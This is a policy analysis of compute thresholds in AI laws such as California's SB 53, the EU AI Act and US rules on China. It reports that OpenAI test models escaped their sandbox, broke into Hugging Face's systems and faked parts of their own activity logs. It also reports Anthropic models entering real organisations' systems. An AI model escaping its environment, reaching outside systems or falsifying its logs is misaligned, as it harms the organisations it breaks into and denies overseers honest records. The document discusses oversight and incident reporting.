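In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Supporters of frontier-AI laws had warned about this kind of event, and it happened in California, which has the best-known such law, SB 53. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

Explanations for this differ. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said the main problem was that no company had met the thresholds when the law passed, and that a secondary problem was the high level of harm in its definitions.

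*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, instead cited the law's requirement of injury, death or catastrophic harm and its exclusion for safety evaluations. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which suggests the problem was that the law did not address unreleased models.

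The wording of the law settles most of this. Under the text the California Legislature passed, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes a reality and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
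- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The incident looks most like a loss of control, but nobody was hurt. It also resembles the cyberattacks in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far below the casualties or damage the definition requires. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing the company had found no sign of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

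The clause on deception comes closest to requiring a report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law's exclusion for evaluations may not apply, because it covers only those meant to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED treated the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. Even without the exclusion, OpenAI would have had to report only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law does not define "materially", and the developer is the first to judge.

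The law's definition of an incident was enough to exclude the break-in. Even if legislators had set the compute threshold at 10^23 operations, OpenAI would have had no clear duty to report the break-in, because it involved no injury and no billion-dollar loss. The threshold may also have excluded it. If legislators had kept the threshold at 10^26 but made every serious break-in reportable, OpenAI's duty would have depended on whether the models had used more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published how many they used.

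Bauer-Kahan's remark about unmet thresholds does not change this. If she meant compute alone, she was wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 had passed 10^26 about seven months before the legislature voted. But she may have meant the combination of tests, since later in the hearing she listed compute, spending, injury and damage together.

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the same compute threshold but a broader definition of an incident. It would have required a report when a covered model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, and this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills and was running for Congress, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That depends on the model's training compute, which is undisclosed, but the bill would have required reports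 in more situations.

SB 53 also covered unreleased models. Its clause on loss of control applies whether or not a model has been released. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months, according to the Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state was supposed to learn about these risks, but companies did not have to report incidents that fell short of injury or catastrophe.

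OpenAI's proposed amendment would change both points. It would extend the law to monitoring during training and evaluation, and to behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The broader description of harm would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not ask for a lower compute threshold, although Constantin's report shows that the company has an interest in defining the incidents narrowly.

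Officials' statements fit this reading. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to require a report each time an AI company has a security incident. That comment concerns the kind of incident, not the size of the model. In November, the Office of the Governor of California published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting.

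Another company's experience is better evidence about compute itself. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. According to Guru, an outside testing firm had mistakenly left the internet connected and the models had been told they were offline, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic said one of the models was not a frontier model, and Guru asked the legislators whether they should lower the threshold for that reason.

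These incidents suggest that the risk depends at least as much on what a company connects a model to, and how closely it monitors the model, as on the size of the training run. Lindsay described three conditions that combined at OpenAI, including reduced safeguards during the tests and an unusually persistent research model. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that reinforcement learning had caused the incident and that a federal institute should regulate it. If he is right, a compute threshold is a poor measure of this risk, because reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's behaviour with a small share of its total compute.

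No one can yet calculate how strongly compute and loss of control are related. Snow emphasised that the state had learned of the summer's incidents from companies that chose to disclose them. KQED pointed out that other developers' silence does not show that they had no incidents. Voluntary disclosures identify the companies that looked for incidents and reported them, which may not be the ones with the most dangerous models.

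The danger that AI systems will build their own successors grows with the share of a company's research that AI does. A company could use AI to speed up its research a great deal without any training run crossing the American threshold.

### Harms that do not depend on scale

The European Union's list of systemic risks includes disinformation and discrimination, which small models can also cause. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides direct evidence on how scale matters for disinformation. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. Anyone who wants a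 persuasive model can therefore start with a modest one and adapt it.

Compute has even less to do with sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from 2022, took 150,000 hours of A100 chip time to train. At 40% utilisation that comes to

150,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 operations

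This is about 1/150 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/1,500 of the American one. It is also below the 10^23 at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. The harm comes from what people use the tool for and how easily they can get it. A more advanced image model would do less of this damage if the company offering it blocked such requests.

Bias depends mainly on the data and on where an organisation uses the model. Amazon abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants after its engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from a decade of applications, mostly from men. It was far too small to meet any compute threshold, but it could have affected thousands of applicants. A frontier model that never sees a job application does not pose that risk. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB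 1047.

Harm to children similarly depends on whether a product is aimed at young people, encourages them to form an emotional attachment, and responds badly when they are in distress. California regulates this through a separate law, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly to take a break. The law applies because of what the product does and has no compute threshold. The Office of the Governor of California lists the state's laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes and fraud alongside its frontier-model law, as different subjects.

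California's legislators used the compute threshold only for dangers that might grow with capability, and used other tests for the rest. The EU's drafters were less careful in listing discrimination alongside weapons. A 10^25 threshold cannot identify the models most likely to discriminate, though the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses address some of that harm.

### Keeping technology from a rival

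Several federal rules, including the Treasury's investment rule and the Commerce Department's chip controls, use compute to limit what China can obtain, whether or not a model is dangerous. A model that is harmless in California is a problem under these rules if a Chinese company trained it with American help.

Chips and data-centre capacity are among the things the US government wants to keep from China, so counting them comes close to measuring that goal directly. Training compute is a much weaker measure of what a rival has already gained. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with less compute than the Treasury's threshold for prohibiting an investment, yet an update of it nearly matched Grok 3.

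A rival can also gain abilities without training a large model, by stealing weights, distilling a stronger model or downloading an open one. Guru called distillation a "huge threat". Limiting exports of large models' weights would stop only one of these routes.

Open models complicate the aim further. Gleason told the Assembly hearing that Chinese laboratories had produced four of the five leading open-weight models and were only months behind the closed American ones. He said an American electricity company that wanted to run a capable model on computers without an internet connection had only Chinese models as practical options. He was concerned about American dependence on Chinese technology, which no limit on China's access can solve.

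### The defence that the line was for risks not yet seen

Supporters of compute thresholds have an answer to much of this. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer weeks after Newsom's veto in 2024, argued that thresholds are for "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop. Nobody can write a test for the setting in which such an ability will cause harm, because it has not caused any yet. The most advanced models are the most likely to develop it first, and in 2024 those were the models trained with the most compute. The article therefore defended the threshold as an initial filter, much as Heim and Koessler had.

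In the article's example, regulators would set the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected of GPT-5, test every model above it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. The article conceded that thresholds are poorly suited to dealing with nonconsensual sexual imagery and racial bias. On this view, that isn't a failure, because nobody should have expected a compute threshold to address those harms.

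That is a good defence of the laws in California and New York, which name weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. It is a weaker defence of the EU's list and does not apply to rules about China. It also assumes that new dangers will appear first in the largest training runs. GPT-5 fits that assumption poorly, because it very likely took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5. OpenAI's o3 also beat most virologists on a difficult test without a record amount of compute.

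The article anticipated some of this. OpenAI had just released o1, its first reasoning model, and the article suggested counting compute used in reinforcement learning or in answering questions, or covering models below the threshold that matched the abilities of those above it. The article called this last idea "a bit of a fudge". It would make the law depend partly on capability tests, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary for most models.

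Regulators' task has also changed. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that once-hypothetical risks had become documented concerns, with models finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases. Once testers have seen an ability in one model, regulators need to find every later model that has it, rather than know where it will appear first. Better algorithms make those later models cheaper to train each year. The Transformer article explicitly left open whether thresholds should rise to follow the frontier or fall to follow known dangers.

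The defence of a compute threshold is strongest for dangers nobody has thought of yet. A regulator has no test for them and no list of the data or products that might cause them, so watching the largest training runs is a sensible use of limited attention. But the laws attach their duties to named harms, and for most of those the evidence now points to more specific causes. The table gives the main cause of each named harm and a judgement of how well training compute identifies the models involved.

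| Problem | Main driver | Link to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse of general models | Scientific knowledge and reasoning, limited by safeguards | Moderate; some worrying models were probably below 10^26 |
| Biological misuse of specialised models | Training data and the purpose of the tool | Weak |
| Cyberattacks | Coding ability, safeguards and the target's defences | Moderate |
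| Loss of control | Training methods, access to outside systems and monitoring | Uncertain, probably weak to moderate |
| AI that builds its successors | Share of a company's research that AI does | Weak for any single training run |
| Disinformation | Training and instructions aimed at persuasion | Weak |
| Sexual deepfakes | Availability of image tools without safeguards | Close to none |
| Bias | Training data and the decision the system is used for | Close to none |
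| Harm to children | Product design and audience | Close to none |
| A rival state's access | Chips, rented computing power and copied models | Strong for computing capacity, weak for one model's training total |

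## What does reliance on the threshold cost, and do the alternatives do better?

A law on AI developers has to say which developers it covers, so legislators who dropped the compute threshold would have to replace it. A weak link between compute and danger is therefore not enough reason to drop it. The case against the threshold depends on how much harm its faults do and whether another test would do less harm.

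### Capable models below the line

Most obviously, a law that relies on the threshold can miss a model it should cover. McCandlish's disclosure means that California's SB 53 required no transparency report on most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic tests its models and publishes results anyway, so the immediate loss is small. But a less careful company that used the same methods and had never trained a larger model would have no duties under the law.

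In 2024, Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model pre-trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations could match an unimproved model pre-trained with 10^26. They still recommended counting only pre-training compute, which makes the total easier to measure but leaves out much of what makes the model capable.

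The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where it wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a law may also cover some models below its threshold. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, while California and New York have no such power. According to Transformer, some versions of SB 1047 also covered models about as capable as those above the threshold. Either provision would cover some of the models that a threshold misses. But somebody has to test models below the threshold to find them, and thresholds were adopted partly to avoid that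 work.

### More models above it

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, and 22 more that might have reached that level. Only Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had central estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

The list also shows how little outsiders can check without a company's help. Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 entries as high-precision. It estimated many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose training compute it knew.

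Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above 10^26. It projects the largest training run from spending on hardware, the price of computing and the length of the run, and assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one much as they have been since 2010. The median forecast is 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario gives 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one gives 80 and 528 for the same years.

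The evidence so far points to the low end of the forecast. The median scenario had the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by September 2026, but the largest that Epoch AI then listed was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The forecast also assumed that the number of notable models would rise 18% a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies and researchers released fewer in 2025 than in 2024. Anthropic also built some of its best models of 2026 with less than 10^26.

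Nobody outside the companies knows the true count, because developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold the details and some large runs may be secret. But the researchers had said that leaving better algorithms out of their forecast was a likely source of error, and developers did rely on better algorithms more than the forecast allowed for. Reaching 80 models by the start of 2028 would now take a sharp return to larger runs.

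David Sacks's objection to Anthropic's proposed 10^25 line concerns this growth. He wrote that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his later claim that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line. McCandlish's disclosure four days after that claim showed it was wrong for most of one leading company's recent models.

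Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold each year, as Epoch AI assumed, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $46 million in late 2026 and $16 million in 2030. A run of 10^25 operations would then cost less than $2 million, which many startups could afford.

The growing count of models is less alarming because regulators deal with companies, and only 12 companies made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A rule can also give small firms light duties, as California's revenue test does. The choice between the two thresholds may matter less by 2030, since Sexton, citing Epoch AI, gives projections for that year of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26. The 357 figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI counts only notable models and misses more of the smaller ones.

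### Who can change the number

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", a line quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 53. Yet *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of a covered model. SB 53, which Newsom later signed, has a weaker procedure because legislators replaced the attorney general's equivalent power with a yearly report, according to a later Assembly analysis.

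| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council blocks it | Up or down | Still 10^25 |
| California SB 1047 | A state agency, by yearly regulation | Up or down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Still 10^26; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
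| FRONTIER Act | Federal officials | Up only | Not enacted |

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law requires it to recommend changes that would keep the first applying to models at the frontier of AI development, the second to developers at the frontier, and the third to well-resourced ones. The definition of a frontier model already fails that standard, because some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier.

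The department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them;
- how simple that judgement is;
- whether outsiders can verify it.

Defenders of the compute threshold usually cite the last three as its strengths. None of the five concerns how well a definition identifies dangerous models, although the department must also consider recent evidence and scientific literature. An official who followed the list closely would find it easier to recommend another compute threshold than a capability test.

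The instruction on federal rules could also keep the threshold at 10^26. The department must align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its choice of 10^26 would give California a reason to keep that figure. The bill's drafters adopted it after the states had copied it from Biden's order.

Timing is another weakness. The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and McCandlish's disclosure, so the first report may draw on such evidence only if officials look for it themselves. Legislators would then have to pass a bill. Ordinary California bills take effect the following January, so a change prompted by the first report would normally begin in 2028. If efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed for a given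 ability would fall by two-thirds during that extra year.

The Commission can move faster, but it has not changed the figure, and it would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold. They say officials should raise it if models just above it prove harmless, or if falling prices bring in small firms that can't easily bear the duties. The choice also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack.

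### Companies already want to use less compute

Dean Ball's 2024 article contrasted compute, which is a cost, with the bank capital that triggers stricter rules. He argued that developers already want to use fewer operations and that a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and has since joined OpenAI.

Ball concluded that regulators had two choices. They could raise the threshold as the largest training runs grew. The rules would then cover only big companies that he thought already took safety seriously, while smaller firms would soon build equally capable models with less compute. Or regulators could keep the threshold fixed and gradually cover much of the industry.

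Anthropic's efficient training has borne out Ball's point about cost, but his examples were weaker. He cited a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters, which does not show that it took less training compute. His example of the Japanese company Sakana AI has clearer legal consequences. Sakana had merged existing open models into one that scored better than either, without any training from scratch. A compute threshold barely captures that kind of improvement.

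For most decisions, the wish to save money on computing far outweighs the wish to avoid regulation. The Future Society's highest estimate was that Parliament's strictest proposals for the AI Act would have added $1.34 million to the cost of a $100 million investment. Cutting a $100 million computing bill by a tenth would save $10 million.

Near the threshold the balance changes. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute to escape the rules generally ends up with a worse model. That holds for large cuts. But suppose a company plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and trims it to just below 10^26. With the average that Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models, the loss in capability is

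0.168 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.016 units

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 1.05 units on the same scale, so users would not notice the difference. A developer close to the threshold can therefore stay below it while giving up almost nothing.

No evidence shows that Anthropic did this. It supported SB 53, wants a lower threshold, and probably has larger models that bring it under the law anyway.

California's revenue test is also an option beyond the two Ball offered. The Hugging Face incident weakens his assumption that big companies need no watching because they take safety seriously. Ball accepted that governments might keep reporting requirements at the frontier, which is close to what California adopted.

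### Did the number crowd out safety standards?

A government that spends its effort deciding which developers to cover may never decide what a safe developer has to do. Ball hints at this criticism. He wanted policymakers to stop using compute to trigger regulation, speed up voluntary technical standards for safety and reliability, and draw up best practices for red-teaming. But he did not claim that work on thresholds had delayed the standards. Sexton comes a little closer to making the criticism when he writes that the pressing question is how to design a policy that captures the most worrying capabilities without holding back development, rather than which definition of a frontier model is technically correct.

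The writings of the threshold's promoters mostly count against the charge that it drew attention away from other policies. Anderljung and colleagues devoted their 2023 paper to safety standards, registration and enforcement, and mentioned 10^26 in an appendix. In 2024, Heim and Koessler could find only four earlier papers on thresholds, too few to have used up the field's attention. They also wrote that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. Biden's order set its thresholds in the same section that called for government guidance on testing.

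California's record gives the charge more support. In 2025 legislators kept the 10^26 threshold but removed independent audits from SB 53, and the final law lets companies write their own safety frameworks. A year later the Office of the Governor of California recommended that the state set the standards itself. That same month, Scott Singer and colleagues wrote in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that regulators in different places had converged on approaches such as whistleblower protection and incident reports, but disagreed about whom and what to cover.

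But legislators dropped the audits to satisfy opponents, not because the threshold had distracted them. They were working on verification at the same time. Newsom has now signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

A narrower and more plausible charge is that a ready-made definition let legislators pass a frontier law without first agreeing on its standards. That would be a drawback only if they would otherwise have agreed on standards, and SB 1047's failure suggests that they might instead have passed no law.

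### Is the threshold really an initial filter?

Heim and Koessler answer most of these complaints by saying that the threshold is only an initial filter. It gives regulators information and makes companies spend money on understanding the risks. Officials may attach some precautions to it, but should be able to lift them if tests show that a model doesn't need them.

A compute threshold used as a filter needs a second stage and a way to correct its mistakes. The EU comes closest to having both. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, and the required evaluations determine which risks the developer has to reduce. But crossing the threshold triggers more than testing, because the full set of duties begins before the Commission has examined the model.

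SB 53 covers developers based solely on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A company above the threshold cannot gain an exemption by showing that its model is harmless, and the state cannot add a dangerous model that falls below it. The law mostly requires disclosure, which is what Heim and Koessler wanted a threshold to trigger, so it places little burden on developers whose models are covered by mistake. Its weakness is that it has no second check to catch dangerous models below the threshold, which would have to be covered by another law.

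In South Korea, a model above 10^26 may escape the duties because it fails another condition, but no model below 10^26 is covered. The Treasury's investment rule uses its threshold least like a filter, because no later test can lift its prohibition on investment in systems above 10^25. The rule separately bans investment in military and surveillance systems, including some below the threshold.

Laws have thus used the threshold in ways its defenders did not recommend, though the two cases call for different remedies. California could keep its threshold and add a power to designate smaller models, but a ban based on compute alone depends on the threshold being set at the right level.

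### Comparing the alternatives

The table rates each way of deciding whom a law covers on five criteria. The first three come from California's review, and the other two are how closely the test tracks danger and how slowly it goes out of date.

| Test of coverage | Known before training | Simple | Outsiders can check | Tied to risk | Slow to go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly, with company or cloud records | Moderately for some harms, weakly for others | No |
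| Capability tests | No | No | Partly, with access to the model | Most closely | No |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Weakly | Yes |
| AI research spending | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Moderately | Mostly |
| Several company features together | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Moderately | Mostly |
| Case-by-case designation | No | No | Only if officials publish their reasons | Closely, if officials are well informed | Yes |
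| Naming companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderately at first | No |
| Baseline duties for all developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misses nobody, but covers harmless models too | Yes |

Capability tests do best on the most important criterion but badly on the others. A developer can't run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Transformer argued that requiring them for every model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that obviously pose no danger, and that startups would suffer most. Cheap public benchmarks could reduce that burden by identifying which finished models are worth testing further, but a law whose obligations begin during training would still need another trigger. Tests also become outdated as models improve. Within two years, Anthropic's models went from scoring near zero on its cybersecurity tests to finding flaws in every major operating system.

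Heim and Koessler discuss a compromise called effective compute, which adjusts the training total for improvements in algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose a company trained a model with 10^25 operations in October 2026, and efficiency gains are counted from October 2023. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, the model's effective total would be 8 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold. If they became three times as efficient each year, the total would be 2.7 × 10^26, above the threshold. Both rates are within the range of published estimates, so the company could not tell whether the law applied to it.

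Revenue is much easier to establish, but it mainly shows who can afford to comply. It also lags, because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earned nothing last year and $600 million this year takes on the heavier duties only next year. A laboratory with no product may never take them on, which is why the FRONTIER Act went back to compute. Research spending is a better guide because it rises with the work that produces dangerous abilities, including many small experiments that never add up to one large training run. But it is hard to establish from a company's accounts, since the company can argue that a data centre serves customers as well as research, and private firms need not publish the figures.

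An entity-based rule can combine several such features. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 staff, and training runs above 10^26 operations. It also has a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. Safe Superintelligence, which is valued at $32 billion and has no product on sale, would meet the valuation test.

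Rules of this type suit risks that come from how a company behaves. They can cover its internal research, its monitoring and all its models at once, including smaller models like the one Anthropic found had entered another organisation's systems. They are poor at catching a small group that fine-tunes an open model for a harmful purpose, because such a group has little or no valuation. Heim and Koessler's compute threshold would also miss that group.

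Case-by-case designation can reach that group's model in principle, but officials have to find out about the model, have the staff to assess it and defend the decision if the developer objects. A company also can't plan for a designation that comes after release. Sexton wants a federal power of this kind, with advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models. Such a power would clearly be useful alongside a general rule, but on its own it would leave regulators to find out for themselves about the models they most need to know about.

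A government can also make agreements with particular companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer of Grok) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

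Officials can apply that list without estimating operations, and it covers Anthropic whether its next model takes 10^25 or 10^27 operations. Its six companies include five of the seven that Sexton had named in May as having frontier models. The other two, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, are missing, and so is Safe Superintelligence. A list of names is accurate on the day officials write it, but someone must then add newcomers, who can refuse to join a voluntary scheme. Becker's proposed limits on self-improvement would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which avoids a fixed list but requires the state to measure speed.

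Baseline duties for every developer remove the need to decide which developers are covered. California's November recommendations take this approach, which the Office of the Governor of California contrasts with Washington's voluntary one. How well it works depends on what the duties are. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations by mid-2025, and outside testing of all of them would have overwhelmed the few organisations able to do it. But a duty to report serious incidents would require nothing of most developers in most years.

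Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers, to catch the most widely used. The comparison supports going further, by applying the lightest duties to everyone and basing heavier ones on better evidence. Every developer would report serious incidents. A compute or spending test would determine which developers must give notice before training and publish safety plans. Capability tests and designation would determine which need outside audits or limits on release.

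Under that arrangement, a mistake about the compute threshold would delay a notice or a report, and a company could not use a small training run to avoid reporting a break-in. Legislators would still have to define a serious incident. SB 53 defined it so narrowly that an intrusion into another company's systems fell outside the definition. A definition that included every software fault would overwhelm the state's emergency office with reports.

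## Does the garbage-can idea explain this history better than its rivals?

Lawmakers chose to use training compute, and they chose a particular number for the threshold. The garbage-can theory holds that people attach ready-made solutions to whatever problem an organisation is about to decide. At least in the United States, it explains the choice of number better than the choice of compute. Four rival explanations each account for part of the history. Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is in drafting records that are not public.

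### Early circulation, different problems and deadlines

If the garbage-can idea is right, the threshold should have circulated before anyone settled which harm it was meant to prevent. That prediction is mostly wrong for Biden's 2023 order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, already named the harms, and the idea of tying legal duties to compute was only months old.

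The garbage-can theory explains the Brussels negotiations better, because the Spanish presidency proposed a compute threshold before the negotiators had settled which harms counted as systemic risks.

The Commerce Department's proposal on cloud customers fits the garbage-can idea less obviously. The problem it addressed, foreign hackers, was older than the threshold, but nobody had designed the threshold with hackers in mind.

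The theory also implies that people will attach one solution to unlike problems. Within fifteen months, federal officials had used training compute, or planned to, in rules about hackers, defence supply, investment in China and the export of model weights. Two of these examples are weaker. The defence-supply argument probably came from the statute rather than a change of aim, and the Treasury chose its own numbers for investment. State legislation hardly fits the theory, because SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act name nearly the same dangers as Biden's order.

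Deadlines mattered in most of these cases, but they usually changed the provisions around the threshold rather than the threshold itself. The exception is the EU, where the number fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in the eight days before the final talks. Even there, the Spanish had proposed using compute seven weeks before the deal. In the United States, Biden's 10^26 was a stopgap that officials never replaced. This is close to what Cohen, March and Olsen called oversight, a decision made while the hard question is still pending elsewhere.

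New York's deadline was the end of 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless legislators let her replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then reached a compromise, and she signed the bill on 19 December. The 10^26 figure had been in the bill since before June and did not change.

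California comes closest to rejecting the threshold one year and adopting it under pressure the next. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Between the two decisions, however, his experts studied the question and advised him to combine compute with other measures, and SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

### Revenue tests and missing thresholds

The revenue tests in later laws are substantial evidence against the garbage-can theory, because legislators added them after public argument about who should have to follow the rules. California's legislators, for example, responded to worries about small firms by reserving the heavier duties for large ones. Cohen and colleagues called this kind of ordinary problem-solving "resolution" and thought it was uncommon.

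A defender of the theory could reply that the legislators solved the problem of burden but left the problem of danger unsolved. They never asked whether 10^26 was the right threshold for identifying a model that could help make a weapon. A defender could also say that a revenue test is itself a ready-made solution, since legislators use such tests in many fields, but this reply is weaker. If adding a revenue test and leaving it out both count as garbage-can behaviour, no law could count against the theory.

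Some drafters did without the threshold. Michigan's HB 4668 uses a spending test, and the first draft of the Great American AI Act used revenue alone. Critics showed which laboratories the revenue test would miss, and the FRONTIER Act then brought compute back, so its drafters had tried an alternative and dropped it for a stated reason. None of these texts has become law, so they are evidence about how people draft, not about what legislatures adopt. This is still the best-documented comparison of alternatives in the American record, and the garbage-can theory gives no reason to expect it.

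When compute returned, though, it returned at the old figure of 10^26, which the critics' argument did not require.

### One tool for problems with one cause

According to the functional-fit explanation, the problems share a cause, the scale of the model, so one tool suits them all. If that is right, we would expect policymakers to use compute where danger grows with scale, adjust the number when the problem changes, and choose another test where scale is irrelevant. Several have acted this way. Whether California's law on companion chatbots applies depends on what the product does. The Treasury set a lower threshold for China because a higher one would have covered almost nothing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department, worried about rented chips, measured the capacity of data centres instead of training compute.

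Other choices are hard to explain this way. The states named biological weapons as a harm but left out the one federal threshold designed for biological models. The EU included discrimination in a list of risks that applies to models starting at 10^25 training operations. No drafter has produced a calculation that connects 10^26 to any particular harm.

Some authors defend a weaker version. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments have agencies able to evaluate models well, cost and compute thresholds may be "the only tenable proxy available". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute thresholds are used mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. On this view, the problems need not share anything but the lack of another early test, which would explain why officials with unrelated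 aims chose the same measure.

This version comes close to the garbage-can account, since convenience joins the tool to the problem in both, but the two lead to different predictions. If officials use compute because they have nothing better, we would expect them to rely on it less as tests improve. The FRONTIER Act partly fits this prediction. Compute would determine which companies it covers, but outside organisations would assess the risks of the largest. Heim and Koessler would expect the threshold to survive even if tests improve, because they see capability tests as a supplement to it.

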